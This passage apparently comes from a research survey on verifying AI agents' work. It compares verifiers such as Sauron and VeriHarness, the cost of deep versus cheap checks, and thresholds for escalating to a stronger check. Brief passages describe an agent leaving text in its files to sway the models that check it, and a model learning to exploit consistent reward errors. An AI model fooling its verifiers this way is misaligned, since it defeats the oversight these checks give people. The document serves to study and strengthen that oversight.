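Autorubric's −0.94 may reflect the scoring method rather than a serious failure. Autorubric can't open the final state, so it can't see the changed value. The researchers counted a refusal to judge as a missed fault on the altered version and as a false alarm on the control, so a verifier that always declined to answer would score −1, even though declining would be sensible. Gandalf's result is more informative, because Gandalf had access to both the trace and the state and still did badly. Archipelago, which reads only the changes in state,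 scored 0.55.

Sauron did worst on faults in the order of events. When the researchers moved an action to after the agent's final reply, Sauron scored 0.69, while Autorubric with the full trace scored 1.00.

The 97% probably overstates how well Sauron would find faults on its own. Each criterion in this test specifies the action or value to check, so Sauron doesn't have to work out what to look for. The researchers also excluded runs where the evidence was ambiguous.

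### Finding real errors in a long trace

TRAIL, the collection of agent traces with hand-marked errors, is a harder test. A verifier has to decide which of 21 error categories each trace contains and where the errors are. When Deshpande and colleagues released TRAIL in 2025, the best model identified both the category and the location for only 11% of errors.

Sanayei and colleagues turned each error category into a criterion of the form "the trace contains no error of this kind". The table shows results with GPT-5.6 Sol. TRAIL's own judge reads the whole trace in one call. The F1 score covers categories only, and the last two columns give the share of annotated errors found.

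| Traces | Verifier | F1 on categories | Location found | Location and category found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent (117) | Sauron | 0.53 | 73% | 44% |
| Research agent (117) | TRAIL's judge | 0.46 | 55% | 22% |
| Coding agent (31) | Sauron | 0.68 | 43% | 10% |
| Coding agent (31) | TRAIL's judge | 0.47 | 21% | 4% |

Sauron gets both the place and the category right for roughly twice as many errors as the judge, but still misses most of them. Some misses may reflect disagreement about the labels, since people can reasonably put the same mistake in different categories. The figures aren't directly comparable with the 11% from 2025, because Sanayei and colleagues first adjusted the predicted locations to a consistent format. The last two columns don't penalise a verifier for flagging too many places.

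Sauron cost $841 on this test, about twice as much as the judge. It may have to examine the entire trace to rule out a type of error, so small queries save little. On the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra, Sauron cost $202 and still beat the judge on GPT-5.6 Sol in every column.

### Which parts of Sauron matter

To find out what each part contributes, the researchers removed one at a time and repeated the test on 860 criteria.

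| Change | Effect on F1 | Cost compared with full Sauron |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the trace | −0.15 | 1.00× |
| Whole trace in the prompt instead of queries | +0.01 | 3.03× |
| No checks on claims | −0.03 | 0.60× |
| No model-based checks, programs only | −0.03 | 0.66× |
| No program-based checks, models only | 0.00 | 1.01× |
| Separate investigation of each criterion | −0.01 | 1.63× |

Access to the trace matters most, but its value is overstated in the evaluation because 354 of the 860 criteria come from the planted-fault test, where many faults are visible only in the trace. On the ordinary runs, Gandalf reached 0.92 without the trace.

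Sauron was slightly more accurate with the whole trace in its prompt than with small queries, but this cost three times as much. So length alone can't explain why the other verifiers had trouble with the full trace. Sauron's investigator is instructed to look actively for conflicts between trace and state, which may explain part of the difference.

Checking claims before using them is Sauron's most distinctive feature, but it adds only 0.03 and accounts for 40% of the cost. Whether the checks are worth keeping depends on the stakes and on whether anyone will read the evidence. They let a person who doubts a verdict look up a claim that the system has already compared with its source.

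### Disagreements about the criteria

Sauron's verdicts differed from the human labels on 65 of the 2,586 criteria in the main test, or 2.5%. The two annotators had disagreed with each other on about 5% before the senior annotator intervened, so this test leaves little room for improvement.

Sanayei and colleagues examined all 65 cases. In 62, Sauron and the annotators disagreed about how to read the criterion, not about what the evidence showed. Sauron usually read it more strictly. One criterion required a report to give a billing date of May 22, 2026. The annotators accepted "May 22", but Sauron rejected it. Another required a report to state debt payments of $2,040. Sauron accepted separate entries of $1,470 and $570, but the annotators didn't. Someone who turns a plan into criteria can avoid many such disagreements by specifying whether a date needs a year and whether separate entries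 that add up to the total are acceptable.

The evidence for Sauron comes from its own developers, and the main tests use one agent in one simulated environment. The researchers didn't train an agent to deceive Sauron. An agent could leave text in its files or messages to sway the models that do the checking, and tests with planted faults don't cover that.

### Checking several attempts without criteria

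Many tasks come without a list of criteria. For these, *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han et al., 2026) has a model attempt the task ten times and uses the differences between attempts to decide what to check. The same model then serves as the verifier, with access to the source files and the record of each attempt.

One part, the resolver, examines claims that differ between attempts. Another, the challenger, looks for errors in claims they all share and for requirements they all missed. In the paper's example, the task is to find a company's 2025 revenue. Two attempts use a draft report and give 100 million, while a third uses the final report and gives 120 million. The resolver checks the version history and chooses 120 million. All three attempts give the figure in dollars, but the challenger finds that the source is in euros. A fresh copy of the model combines the findings, selects the best attempt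 and corrects it.

Agreement between attempts is weak evidence that a claim is right. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 434 professional tasks ten times each. When all ten attempts gave the same value for a claim, that value was wrong 34% of the time. When the attempts differed, at least one was right for 74% of claims, but the most common value was right for only 47%, so a majority vote would discard many correct answers.

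The table gives average scores on five sets of long tasks, such as building spreadsheets and writing legal memos.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Verifier with the same files and tools, no special procedure | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, selection only | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, selection and correction | 53.4 | 56.1 |
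| Best of the ten attempts, chosen with the official grades | 62.7 | 63.1 |

VeriHarness does better than the simpler verifier, but using it only to select among attempts achieves less than a third of the gain that always choosing the best attempt would give. Part of its advantage comes from a library of written advice on common errors in documents and spreadsheets. Removing the library lowers the final score with Opus from 56.1 to 53.8.

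Selecting one of ten attempts costs $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Opus, and correcting the selected attempt costs about three times as much. These figures depend on discounts for text the model has already processed, and they exclude the cost of producing the ten attempts. The researchers spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $4 each, so producing ten usually costs far more than choosing among them.

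Errors that all ten attempts share are the hardest for VeriHarness to correct. Selection gained only 0.6 points on tasks where every attempt gave the same answer, compared with 6.1 where they differed, since choosing between identical answers can't help much. The challenger is supposed to catch these shared errors. It never rejected a claim that all ten attempts had right, but it left many shared errors uncorrected. In about 70% of those cases, it checked a correct intermediate result, while the error was in a later step. In the chair plan, this would be like confirming that the price on sheet A is $40 without checking whether 200 chairs are enough.

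The challenger needs guidance on where else to look for such errors. The researchers let the model revise its library of advice based on graded failures from practice tasks. This raised scores on new tasks of the same kinds by 6.8 points on one set and 3.7 on another. The revised libraries include a warning not to treat a calculation as confirmed just because it matches the other attempts.

### Working backwards from the result

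*AgentV-RL* uses two agents to check a solution. One works forward, checking whether each step follows from the last. The other starts from the conclusion and identifies what must be true for it to hold, which can expose a condition that the solution never met. The system averages their scores to choose the best solution.

In *AgentV-RL*, checking both forward and backward worked better than either alone, but it took 8,349 tokens and 323 seconds per check, against 2,560 tokens and 119 seconds for the base model. Most of the tests are on mathematics, and the verifying agents read only the written solution, never a record of actions. The backward check might also suit agents' work, though the experiments don't test this. Starting from "250 chairs ordered", a verifier would look for an order, a payment and a confirmed delivery date, including any that the plan omitted.

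## What does deep checking cost, and when is a cheap verifier the better choice?

Suppose checking the chair plan against both price sheets costs 20 cents. That is well worth spending before an $8,000 order, but probably not each time an agent picks a file name. Whether a deep check is worthwhile depends on its price, how often plans are flawed, and how much damage an undetected flaw would do.

### What to count

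Providers of language models charge by the token, so the price of one check is roughly

cost = a × T_new + b × T_cached + c × T_out + tool fees,

where T_new is text the model reads for the first time, T_cached is text it has already processed in an earlier call, T_out is text it writes, and a, b and c are the prices per token. Output usually costs more than input. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a study of fact-checking, uses prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Cached input is cheaper than new input, which can change which verifier is cheapest. In the planted-fault test by Sanayei and colleagues, Sauron read 57.8 million tokens and Autorubric with the full trace read 36.3 million. Sauron still cost less per check ($0.21 against $0.26), mainly because 80% of its input was cached, compared with 13% for Autorubric.

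A verifier's tool fees can exceed its token costs. In *VEX-Bench*, an agent checked misleading articles written by language models, and web searches at 2.5 cents each made up about two-thirds of the estimated cost of checking. The two cheapest models wrote an article for about 0.1 cents, while checking an article cost over 20 cents.

The number of calls also affects token use, because each call may process the earlier text again. Agents in *The Verifier Tax* (2026) made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many calls when they worked with a verifier, but used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Some runs used far more tokens than average. With GLM-4-9B, a small model, the top 5% of runs by token use took at least 355,000 tokens each.

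Deep checking is also slow. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) timed two verifiers on a single GPU. A small scorer took 1.66 seconds to score 32 mathematical solutions, while a generative verifier took 3,424 seconds (57 minutes) to check each of them twice. Running checks in parallel can shorten the wait. Sauron took 17 minutes to grade ten agent runs one after another, but under four minutes when it graded up to eight at once.

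The remaining costs, which the provider's bill doesn't include, are any human review of the plans the verifier flags and the losses from the flawed plans it passes.

### Reported costs

Two more papers report what verifiers cost, one for citations and one for proofs. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for citation verifiers, compares fixed rules, single calls to a language model, and agents that make up to five tool calls per citation. Barkallah and colleagues paid $30.07 for 1,600 proof checks when the judge read each proof whole, and $264.24 for the same number when it read block by block.

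| Method | Source | What the cost covers | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | *HALLMARK* | One citation | A fraction of a cent |
| One call to a language model | *HALLMARK* | One citation | Cents |
| Agent with tools | *HALLMARK* | One citation | 2 to 5 times a single call |
| Judge, whole proof | Barkallah and colleagues | One proof | $0.02 |
| Judge, block by block | Barkallah and colleagues | One proof | $0.17 |
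| Judge that reads only the agent's response | Sanayei and colleagues | One criterion | $0.02, 14 seconds |
| Sauron | Sanayei and colleagues | One criterion | $0.21, 30 seconds |
| Fact-checking agent | *VEX-Bench* | One article by a cheap model | Over $0.20 |
| DeepFact-Eval | Huang and colleagues | One claim | $1.16 |
| OSVERIFY | Nie and colleagues | One solution | 187,000 tokens |
| Small scorer | Montgomery and colleagues | 32 solutions | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ operations |
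| Generative verifier, one check each | Montgomery and colleagues | 32 solutions | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ operations |
| Verifier attached to an agent | *The Verifier Tax* | One run | 2.0 to 2.8 times the tokens |

These figures aren't directly comparable, because a criterion, a claim and a proof take different amounts of work to check, the verifiers ran on different models, and prices change. Comparisons within one source are safer but can still mislead. The generative verifier in the table needed 76 times as many operations as the small scorer, partly because it has 32 billion parameters and the scorer has 1.5 billion.

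The benefit of a more expensive method also depends on the material being checked. On competition proofs, Barkallah and colleagues' two methods both found around 90% of the faulty steps after eight runs. The block method cost nine times as much but reported fewer nonexistent errors. On research papers, which are longer and harder, it also found many more of the real errors.

### The break-even condition

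Let p be the share of plans that are flawed. A verifier has a price per check c, a detection rate D and a false-rejection rate F. Let L be the loss from each flawed plan that gets through and R the cost of dealing with each false alarm. The expected cost per plan is then

c + p(1 − D)L + (1 − p)FR.

Writing this once for the deep verifier and once for the cheap one, and comparing the two, shows that the deep verifier pays when

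p(D_deep − D_cheap)L > (c_deep − c_cheap) + (1 − p)(F_deep − F_cheap)R.

The left side is the value of the extra errors caught, and the right side is the extra price of checking plus the cost of any extra false alarms.

In the planted-fault test, Sauron detected 97% of faults at $0.21 per check. Autorubric, reading only the agent's response, detected 51% at $0.02. If 10% of plans are flawed and false alarms cost nothing, Sauron is worth the extra $0.19 per check when a missed error costs more than about $4 (0.10 × 0.46 × L > $0.19, where L is the cost of a missed error). The table shows this threshold for other shares of flawed plans. The last column shows how many of Sauron's flags would be correct, given its false-rejection rate of 2%.

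| Share of plans that are flawed | Break-even loss per missed error | Sauron's flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.83 | 98% |
| 10% | $4.13 | 84% |
| 1% | $41 | 33% |
| 0.1% | $413 | 5% |

If a mistake in the chair plan would waste the whole $8,000, Sauron would be worth its price even if only one plan in 19,000 were flawed. But as the last column shows, when flaws are rare, most flags are false, even from a very accurate verifier, and people have to sort through them. For this reason, *HALLMARK* concludes that checking citations with language models is worthwhile only when bad citations are common or a person reviews the flags before anyone acts on them.

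Sauron has the advantage on false alarms in this comparison, because Autorubric wrongly flagged 68% of the sound cases. If 10% of plans are flawed, Sauron is cheaper whenever a false alarm costs more than 32 cents (38 seconds of someone's time at $30 an hour), even if missed errors do no harm.

A developer would do better with no verifier than with a judge that flags sound work more often than flawed work, so such a judge is a poor baseline. Compared with no verifier, Sauron breaks even when each missed error costs $2.16 if false alarms are free, or about $3.10 if each false alarm costs $5. Agent-as-a-Judge is a stronger baseline, with 78% detection at $0.07. Compared with it, Sauron breaks even at $7.37 per missed error. That figure also ignores the cost of false alarms, and Agent-as-a-Judge raises far more of them than Sauron.

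These thresholds are probably too low for real plans. Sauron's 97% was measured on planted faults, using criteria that specify what to check. The formula also assumes that catching an error avoids the whole loss, but someone still has to repair the plan. The $0.21 covers only one criterion, while an ordinary run in the main test had 26 and cost about $3 to check. On those ordinary runs, Sauron cost $222 more than Autorubric and caught 110 more unmet criteria, or about $2 for each extra catch.

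### A deep check on a cheap model

A developer can save money by running the deeper method on a cheaper model. Sanayei and colleagues ran their verifiers on eight models, and the following results cover all 100 ordinary runs.

| Verifier | Model | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.96 | $297.69 |
| Sauron | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.94 | $59.79 |
| Sauron | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.91 | $7.80 |
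| Autorubric | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.65 | $76.09 |

Sauron on the cheapest model did much better than Autorubric on the strongest one, at about a tenth of the price. With Sol instead of Luna, Sauron cost $290 more, caught 42 more unmet criteria (about $7 each), and made 24 fewer false rejections. Whether the upgrade is worth the money depends on L and R.

In citation checking, too, cheap judges did about as well as expensive ones at deciding whether a source supports a claim, as described earlier. In *HALLMARK*, Claude Opus 4.7 cost the most per citation but was average at avoiding false alarms, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was among the cheapest and had the second-lowest false-alarm rate. The agentic versions cost more without a proportional gain.

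A verifier's results also depend on how it uses its tokens. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) describes a system that generates practice websites for training agents and checks whether the tasks on them are feasible. With a single language model as verifier, 70.4% of the resulting tasks were feasible. Several coordinated checks raised this to 87.4% with nearly the same number of tokens by rechecking only the kinds of defect that an earlier finding was likely to affect. The system also repaired the defects it found, so verification alone may not account for the whole gain.

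### Picking the best of many answers

The strongest evidence for cheap verifiers comes from tasks where a model writes many solutions and a system has to pick one. In these tasks, money spent on checking could instead pay for more solutions.

Montgomery and colleagues had a model with 32 billion parameters answer competition problems from AIME 2025 and science questions from GPQA. The simplest way to choose among the answers is a majority vote. Their small scorer can improve on it by weighting the votes, so that the chosen answer a* is the one whose solutions have the highest total score:

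a* = argmax_a Σ r(s_i), summed over the solutions s_i that give answer a.

Suppose three solutions give the answer 12, with scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, and two give 15, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4. A solution that gives 15 has the highest single score, but 12 wins the weighted vote by 1.6 to 1.3. Another version ranks answers by their average score, minus a penalty for answers that few solutions give.

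| Way of choosing among 32 solutions | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 51.9% | 56.9% |
| Highest score | 60.8% | 63.9% |
| Majority vote | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| Vote weighted by score | 68.8% | 65.0% |
| Average score with penalty | 69.1% | 65.6% |

On AIME, the scorer alone did worse than a simple vote, but combining it with the vote helped by about 2.5 percentage points. The scorer added 2% to the computation needed to write the solutions, while checking each solution once with the generative verifier would have added more than 150%.

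The paper's main result is that the combined method beats generative verification by up to 15.3 points on AIME 2025 at an equal budget. That gap occurs at 13.8 minutes, when, by the paper's own timings, the generative method can write and check only one or two solutions and the combined method can handle 16. At 15.7 minutes, when the generative method can handle about four solutions, the gap is only 2.8 points. Generative verification with two checks per solution takes the lead above 22.5 minutes, or above 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, which is slightly more than it takes to write 32 solutions. Lightweight scoring is therefore the better choice while extra solutions still improve the results, and written checks are better once extra solutions stop helping.

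A scorer's advantage also depends on what it replaces. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) compared small scorers with running a program's full set of tests, on hardware that costs roughly the same to rent. On CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems, the larger scorer was nearly eight times as fast as the tests but picked a correct program for only 6.3% of problems, against 20.7% with the full tests. On school mathematics problems solved by short programs, the tests were already fast, at 88 programs per second. The scorer handled 114 per second, but accuracy fell from 98% to 87%.

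Running a few quick tests was more useful than relying on a scorer's quick judgment. When Orlanski and colleagues ran only the first ten tests for each CodeContests problem and then took a majority vote, they got 17.1% right at 121 programs per second. Replacing the vote with the scorer raised accuracy to 18.1% but nearly halved the speed. The scorers often rated programs highly despite small bugs that running even one test can expose. Many plans can be tested in similar ways, such as by adding up the costs or confirming that a file exists.

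### Scoring steps or whole answers

Scoring each step of an answer requires more labelling than scoring the whole answer, and it does not always make a verifier better. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared discriminative verifiers, which need less compute, with generative ones built on the same base models. They tested a version of each that scored steps and a version that scored the whole answer. In mathematics, the discriminative verifier did better when it scored steps, but both generative verifiers did better still. On multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, including law and health, the two discriminative verifiers did about equally well. The generative step verifier did poorly, and the generative whole-answer verifier was the most reliable of the four.

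The generative verifiers averaged ten written checks per answer on those 14 fields, so this isn't an equal-budget comparison. It supports choosing a lightweight whole-answer scorer over a lightweight step scorer outside mathematics, but not over a written check that fits a developer's budget.

Lee and colleagues give two main reasons for the poor results of step scoring, the first of which is solution length. If a verifier wrongly flags 2% of sound steps and rejects a solution after a single flag, it passes 82% of sound ten-step solutions but only 36% of sound fifty-step ones. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, a step scorer's error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while a whole-answer scorer's error stays within a fixed bound. But the bound for the whole-answer scorer largely restates their assumption that the variance of its error doesn't grow with length.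 The better evidence is their measurements, in which both kinds of step verifier lost accuracy relative to the whole-answer verifiers as solutions got longer.

The other reason is training data. A language model labelled the steps for the 14 fields, and some of its labels are wrong. To train the generative step verifier, the researchers also discarded every written check that disagreed with a step label. This removed many checks of long solutions, so few were left for training.

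The scoring rule also puts step verifiers at a disadvantage, because it counts a solution as correct if its final answer is correct. In ProcessBench, 15.3% of cases contain a wrong step but still reach the right answer, and step verifiers did especially badly on them. A verifier that rejects such a solution is marked wrong even though it has found a real error. This scoring is reasonable when someone only needs the answer, but less reasonable for a plan, where an agent may carry out the wrong step before a later one corrects it.

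### Selection and certification

Khalifa and colleagues compared ThinkPRM, their trained generative verifier, with an untrained judge on solutions to 200 competition problems. Both verifiers had the same number of tokens and were prompted to keep rechecking their work. ThinkPRM scored 7.2% higher. The judge got worse after about 16,000 tokens, while ThinkPRM continued to benefit from the extra length. Since both verifiers reason in writing, this result favours training a verifier over prompting one, but it does not show whether written checks are worth more than quick scores. ThinkPRM also beat a discriminative scorer by 15 F1 points on these problems, but it used far more computation.

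These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differ. Montgomery and colleagues tested selection, where a verifier has to rank a good solution above the bad ones. In the ThinkPRM test, the verifier had to judge each solution on its own, which is closer to certifying a plan. Suppose a scorer gives a sound plan 0.9 and a flawed one 0.8. It ranks them correctly, but both would pass an approval threshold of 0.5. A verifier can therefore be good at selection without recognising any particular error. Of the PRMs that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained on different labels, for example, the one that was slightly better at picking answers was much worse at locating mistakes.

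Selection can also use agreement between solutions, which certification lacks. Most of the improvement on AIME 2025 came from the vote. A vote requires answers that a program can match, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter, but two sound plans for the same event may have few steps in common. Different versions of a plan can also share a mistake, as the repeated attempts in the VeriHarness study often did.

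A lightweight verifier can also be good enough for training a model. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that training on answers to health questions tolerates errors in the rewards. The reference verifiers needed 2.7 times as many calls and 2.8 to 3.9 times as many tokens as the lighter ones chosen for training. Random mistakes probably matter little when spread over thousands of grades, but consistent ones are more dangerous because a model can learn to exploit them, as in the PRM experiment by Tiwari and colleagues.

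## How can a cheap verifier decide when a deep one is needed?

A system can score every plan with a lightweight verifier and run a deep one on only some of them. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) worked out which plans should get the deep check. Under their policy, the system accepts a plan that scores above an upper threshold, rejects one that scores below a lower threshold, and calls the deep verifier for anything in between.

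### Why two thresholds

Let W be the cheap verifier's score for a plan, from 0 to 1. Let g be 1 if the plan is sound and 0 if it is flawed. The deep verifier's verdict defines g, so the theory treats that verifier as never wrong. Let α₁ be the share of plans that are sound and α₀ the share that are flawed. The best policy minimises

Pr(deep check) + λ₁ Pr(accept | g = 0) + λ₂ Pr(reject | g = 1).

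The first term is the share of plans that get a deep check. The second and third are the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates among decisions made on the lightweight verifier's score alone. The developer sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂ according to how bad each kind of mistake is compared with running a deep check.

Kiyani and colleagues then assume that the cheap verifier is calibrated, so that Pr(g = 1 | W = w) = w for every score w. The expected cost of each action now depends only on the score. If one deep check costs 1, then:

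- accepting the plan costs λ₁(1 − W)/α₀, because the plan is flawed with probability 1 − W;
- rejecting it costs λ₂W/α₁, because the plan is sound with probability W.

The best policy takes the cheapest of the three actions for each plan, so its average cost is

E[min{1, λ₁(1 − W)/α₀, λ₂W/α₁}],

where E stands for the average over all plans. As the score rises, accepting becomes cheaper and rejecting becomes more expensive, while the price of a deep check stays the same. Accepting is cheaper than checking when W > 1 − α₀/λ₁, and rejecting is cheaper than checking when W < α₁/λ₂. These are the two thresholds.

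In terms of the break-even condition, λ₁/α₀ is the loss from one missed flaw divided by the loss from running one deep check. If the losses from a missed flaw and a false rejection are each less than twice the loss from a deep check, the thresholds cross and the deep verifier is never worth calling.

### An example with 1,000 plans

Suppose 70% of plans are sound, λ₁ = 6 and λ₂ = 3.5. Missing a flaw is then as bad as running 6/0.3 = 20 deep checks, and rejecting a sound plan is as bad as running 3.5/0.7 = 5. The upper threshold is 1 − 0.3/6 = 0.95 and the lower is 0.7/3.5 = 0.20. Suppose also that the lightweight verifier gives only three scores.

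| Score | Plans | Flawed plans | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Cost of a deep check | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 600 | 12 | 0.4 | 4.9 | 1 | Accept |
| 0.50 | 200 | 100 | 10 | 2.5 | 1 | Deep check |
| 0.06 | 200 | 188 | 18.8 | 0.3 | 1 | Reject |

The system calls the deep verifier for 20% of the plans. It accepts 12 of the 300 flawed plans (4%) and rejects 12 of the 700 sound ones (1.7%). The average cost per plan, including mistakes, is 0.50, half that of checking every plan deeply.

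A real deep verifier also makes mistakes. If it caught 97% of the flaws it was shown, as Sauron did with planted faults, it would accept three more flawed plans, raising the false-acceptance rate to 5%.

### Sharpness

A useful verifier must be calibrated and also sharp, meaning that many of its scores are close to 0 or 1. A verifier that gave every plan 0.70 in this example would be perfectly calibrated, but every plan would fall between the thresholds and need a deep check.

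Kiyani and colleagues measured sharpness as the average distance of a verifier's scores from 0.5, so its maximum is 0.5. They had DeepSeek-Chat, a general-purpose language model, score solutions to MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels. On level 2, sharpness was 0.467, and the scores averaged 0.90 for correct solutions and 0.33 for wrong ones. On level 5, sharpness fell to 0.358, and the averages were closer together, at 0.64 and 0.26. A cheap verifier therefore saves the least money on hard problems, where a developer probably needs the most checks.

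### Confidently wrong acceptances

The policy never sends a high-scoring plan to the deep verifier, so it depends on high scores being accurate. Suppose some plans in the example attribute a plausible figure to the wrong document. The lightweight verifier can't open the document, so it gives these plans 0.98. As a result, only 90% of the plans with that score are sound, not 98%.

The system still calls the deep verifier for 20% of plans, so the call rate doesn't reveal the change. But it now accepts 60 of 348 flawed plans, or 17%. With the same weights, the average penalty per plan rises from 0.50 to 1.30, which is higher than if the deep verifier checked every plan.

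Experiments on mathematics suggest how large this problem can be. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026), GPT-4o mini judged answers to school mathematics problems from models of different sizes, without seeing the correct answers. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. As in the study by Zhou, Xu and colleagues, errors by stronger models were harder to detect. The verifier gave only yes/no verdicts, so a score with two thresholds might have caught some of these errors.

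A developer can't find this problem by looking at the lightweight verifier's verdicts. Rajput and colleagues also trained a model repeatedly on corrected versions of the answers the verifier had rejected. The verifier classified about 3% of the answers the system delivered as wrong. The true figure ranged from 14% to 32%, because the training made the model worse and the verifier didn't detect it. These figures come from a single training run, but the gap is too large to be explained by chance variation between runs.

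On harder problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of a model's wrong answers, while GPT-4.1, a better verifier, accepted only about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected roughly 15% of the correct ones.

### Random deep checks

Kiyani and colleagues' online algorithm, Selective Strong Verification (SSV), doesn't assume that the cheap verifier is calibrated. The developer sets a target for each error rate, and the algorithm moves the thresholds as results come in:

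1. The cheap verifier scores a plan.
2. If the score is between the thresholds, the system calls the deep verifier.
3. If the score is above or below both thresholds, the system usually accepts or rejects the plan without a deep check. With a small probability q, it calls the deep verifier anyway and follows its verdict.
4. After each deep check, the algorithm adjusts the thresholds.

The random checks in step 3 are necessary because the system would otherwise get no feedback on the plans it accepts. If nearly every plan scored above the upper threshold, it could accept flawed plans indefinitely without detecting any of them.

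When a deep check finds a flaw, the upper threshold τ changes as follows:

τ ← τ + η(1[W > τ] − e) / q.

Here η is the step size, e is the target false-acceptance rate, and 1[W > τ] is 1 if the score was above τ and 0 otherwise. For plans between the thresholds, q is 1. Suppose η = 0.01, e = 0.05 and the system checks 10% of the plans it would otherwise accept. Finding a flaw in one of those plans raises τ by 0.095, while finding one in a plan between the thresholds lowers τ by 0.0005. Dividing by q makes each flaw in the 10% sample count ten times, to account for the plans that the system didn't check. A similar rule adjusts the lower threshold whenever a deep check finds that a plan is sound.

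In the example with hidden wrong-source errors, random checks on 5% of the 600 high-scoring plans would find about three flawed plans, whereas the developer would expect fewer than one if the scores were calibrated. The algorithm would then raise the upper threshold. But the flawed and sound plans in this group all have the same score, so no threshold can separate them. To bring the false-acceptance rate back to 4%, the system would have to send about two-thirds of all plans to the deep verifier. Random checks can therefore reveal that a lightweight verifier is overconfident, but they can't improve its ability to distinguish flawed plans from sound ones.

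They also reveal only errors that the deep verifier can find. A deep verifier that doesn't open cited documents may miss the same wrong-source errors, and the algorithm will count those plans as sound.

### What the algorithm guarantees

The guarantee holds for any sequence of plans and any cheap verifier, however bad. If the sequence contains N flawed plans, then with probability at least 1 − δ the false-acceptance rate is at most e + Δ, where

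Δ = (1 + 2η/q) / (ηN) + √(2 log(4/δ) / (Nq)) + log(4/δ) / (3Nq),

and q is now the smallest probability of a random check. The same bound applies to false rejections, with N as the number of sound plans.

The allowance Δ can be large. With η = 0.05, q = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it is about 0.35 for 1,000 flawed plans and 0.03 for 100,000. After the first 1,000 flawed plans, a developer who aimed for a 5% false-acceptance rate would be guaranteed only that the rate is at most about 40%. Raising q makes the guarantee tighter but requires more deep checks, and the guarantee does not limit how many the system makes.

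The guarantee also covers only the average over all flawed plans. In the first example, the system accepted 12 of 300 flawed plans. If those 12 were the only plans with a wrong-source citation, the system would have missed every error of that type while its overall miss rate stayed at 4%. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only on average, because the decision depends only on the score, not on the content of the problem or response.

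### Results on mathematics and Sudoku

In the mathematics test, GPT-4o mini wrote solutions to each MATH problem one at a time until the system accepted one or the budget ran out. DeepSeek-Chat was the lightweight verifier. With both targets at 5%, the final error rates were between 4.3% and 5.3% at all three difficulty levels tested, much closer to the targets than the guarantee requires. Step sizes and starting thresholds varied by level and target, so a developer with a new task might not get this close at first.

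On the hardest problems, the system reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem. When it ran the strong check on every solution, it reached 63.5% accuracy with 2.8 checks per problem. The reduction in strong checks was larger on 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, where the system judged each move separately.

| Policy | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check on every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |
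| SSV, both targets 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| SSV, both targets 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| SSV, both targets 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| SSV, both targets 30% | 34.5% | 0.68 |
| Cheap verifier only | 33.6% | 0 |

With targets of 1%, the system made 46% fewer strong checks and solved almost as many puzzles. However, the strong verifiers in both tests used answer keys, which don't exist for most plans. GPT-4o compared each mathematical solution with the reference answer, and a program compared each Sudoku move with the puzzle's only solution.

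SSV did much worse with weaker cheap verifiers. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) tested it with two small models, of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, on four sets of problems. In the main comparison, both exceeded the 20% target for false acceptances on every set. On MATH, the rates were 77% and 58%, and even wrong answers had average scores of about 0.83. With the MATH problems in other orders, the rate for the larger model ranged from 20% to 36%. These results are consistent with the guarantee, because the allowance Δ is very large with only 400 MATH problems, but they mean that a developer shouldn't rely on the target after a few hundred plans.

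### Other reasons to call the deep verifier

A system can also escalate (call the deep verifier) for reasons other than a middling score. Researchers have tested some of these rules, but none on ordinary written plans.

| Escalate when... | In the chair plan | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The input is unlike the scorer's training data | The scorer has seen few event plans | Tested on pairs of responses |
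| Quick checks disagree | Some checks flag step 5 and others pass it | Tested on mathematics |
| The agent reaches a certain stage | The agent is about to finish | Tested on coding agents |
| A mistake would be expensive | The order costs $8,000 | Inference |
| A step cites a source | Step 3 cites sheet A | Inference |
| Later steps depend on the result | The order depends on attendance | Inference |
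| The scorer tends to miss a certain type of error | Wrong-source errors | Inference |

**Unfamiliar inputs.** *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small scorer that is trained to pick the better of two responses and also estimates how far each pair is from its training data. The system sends the most unfamiliar pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. This rule can catch some confident mistakes, because a scorer may be confident even about inputs unlike its training data.

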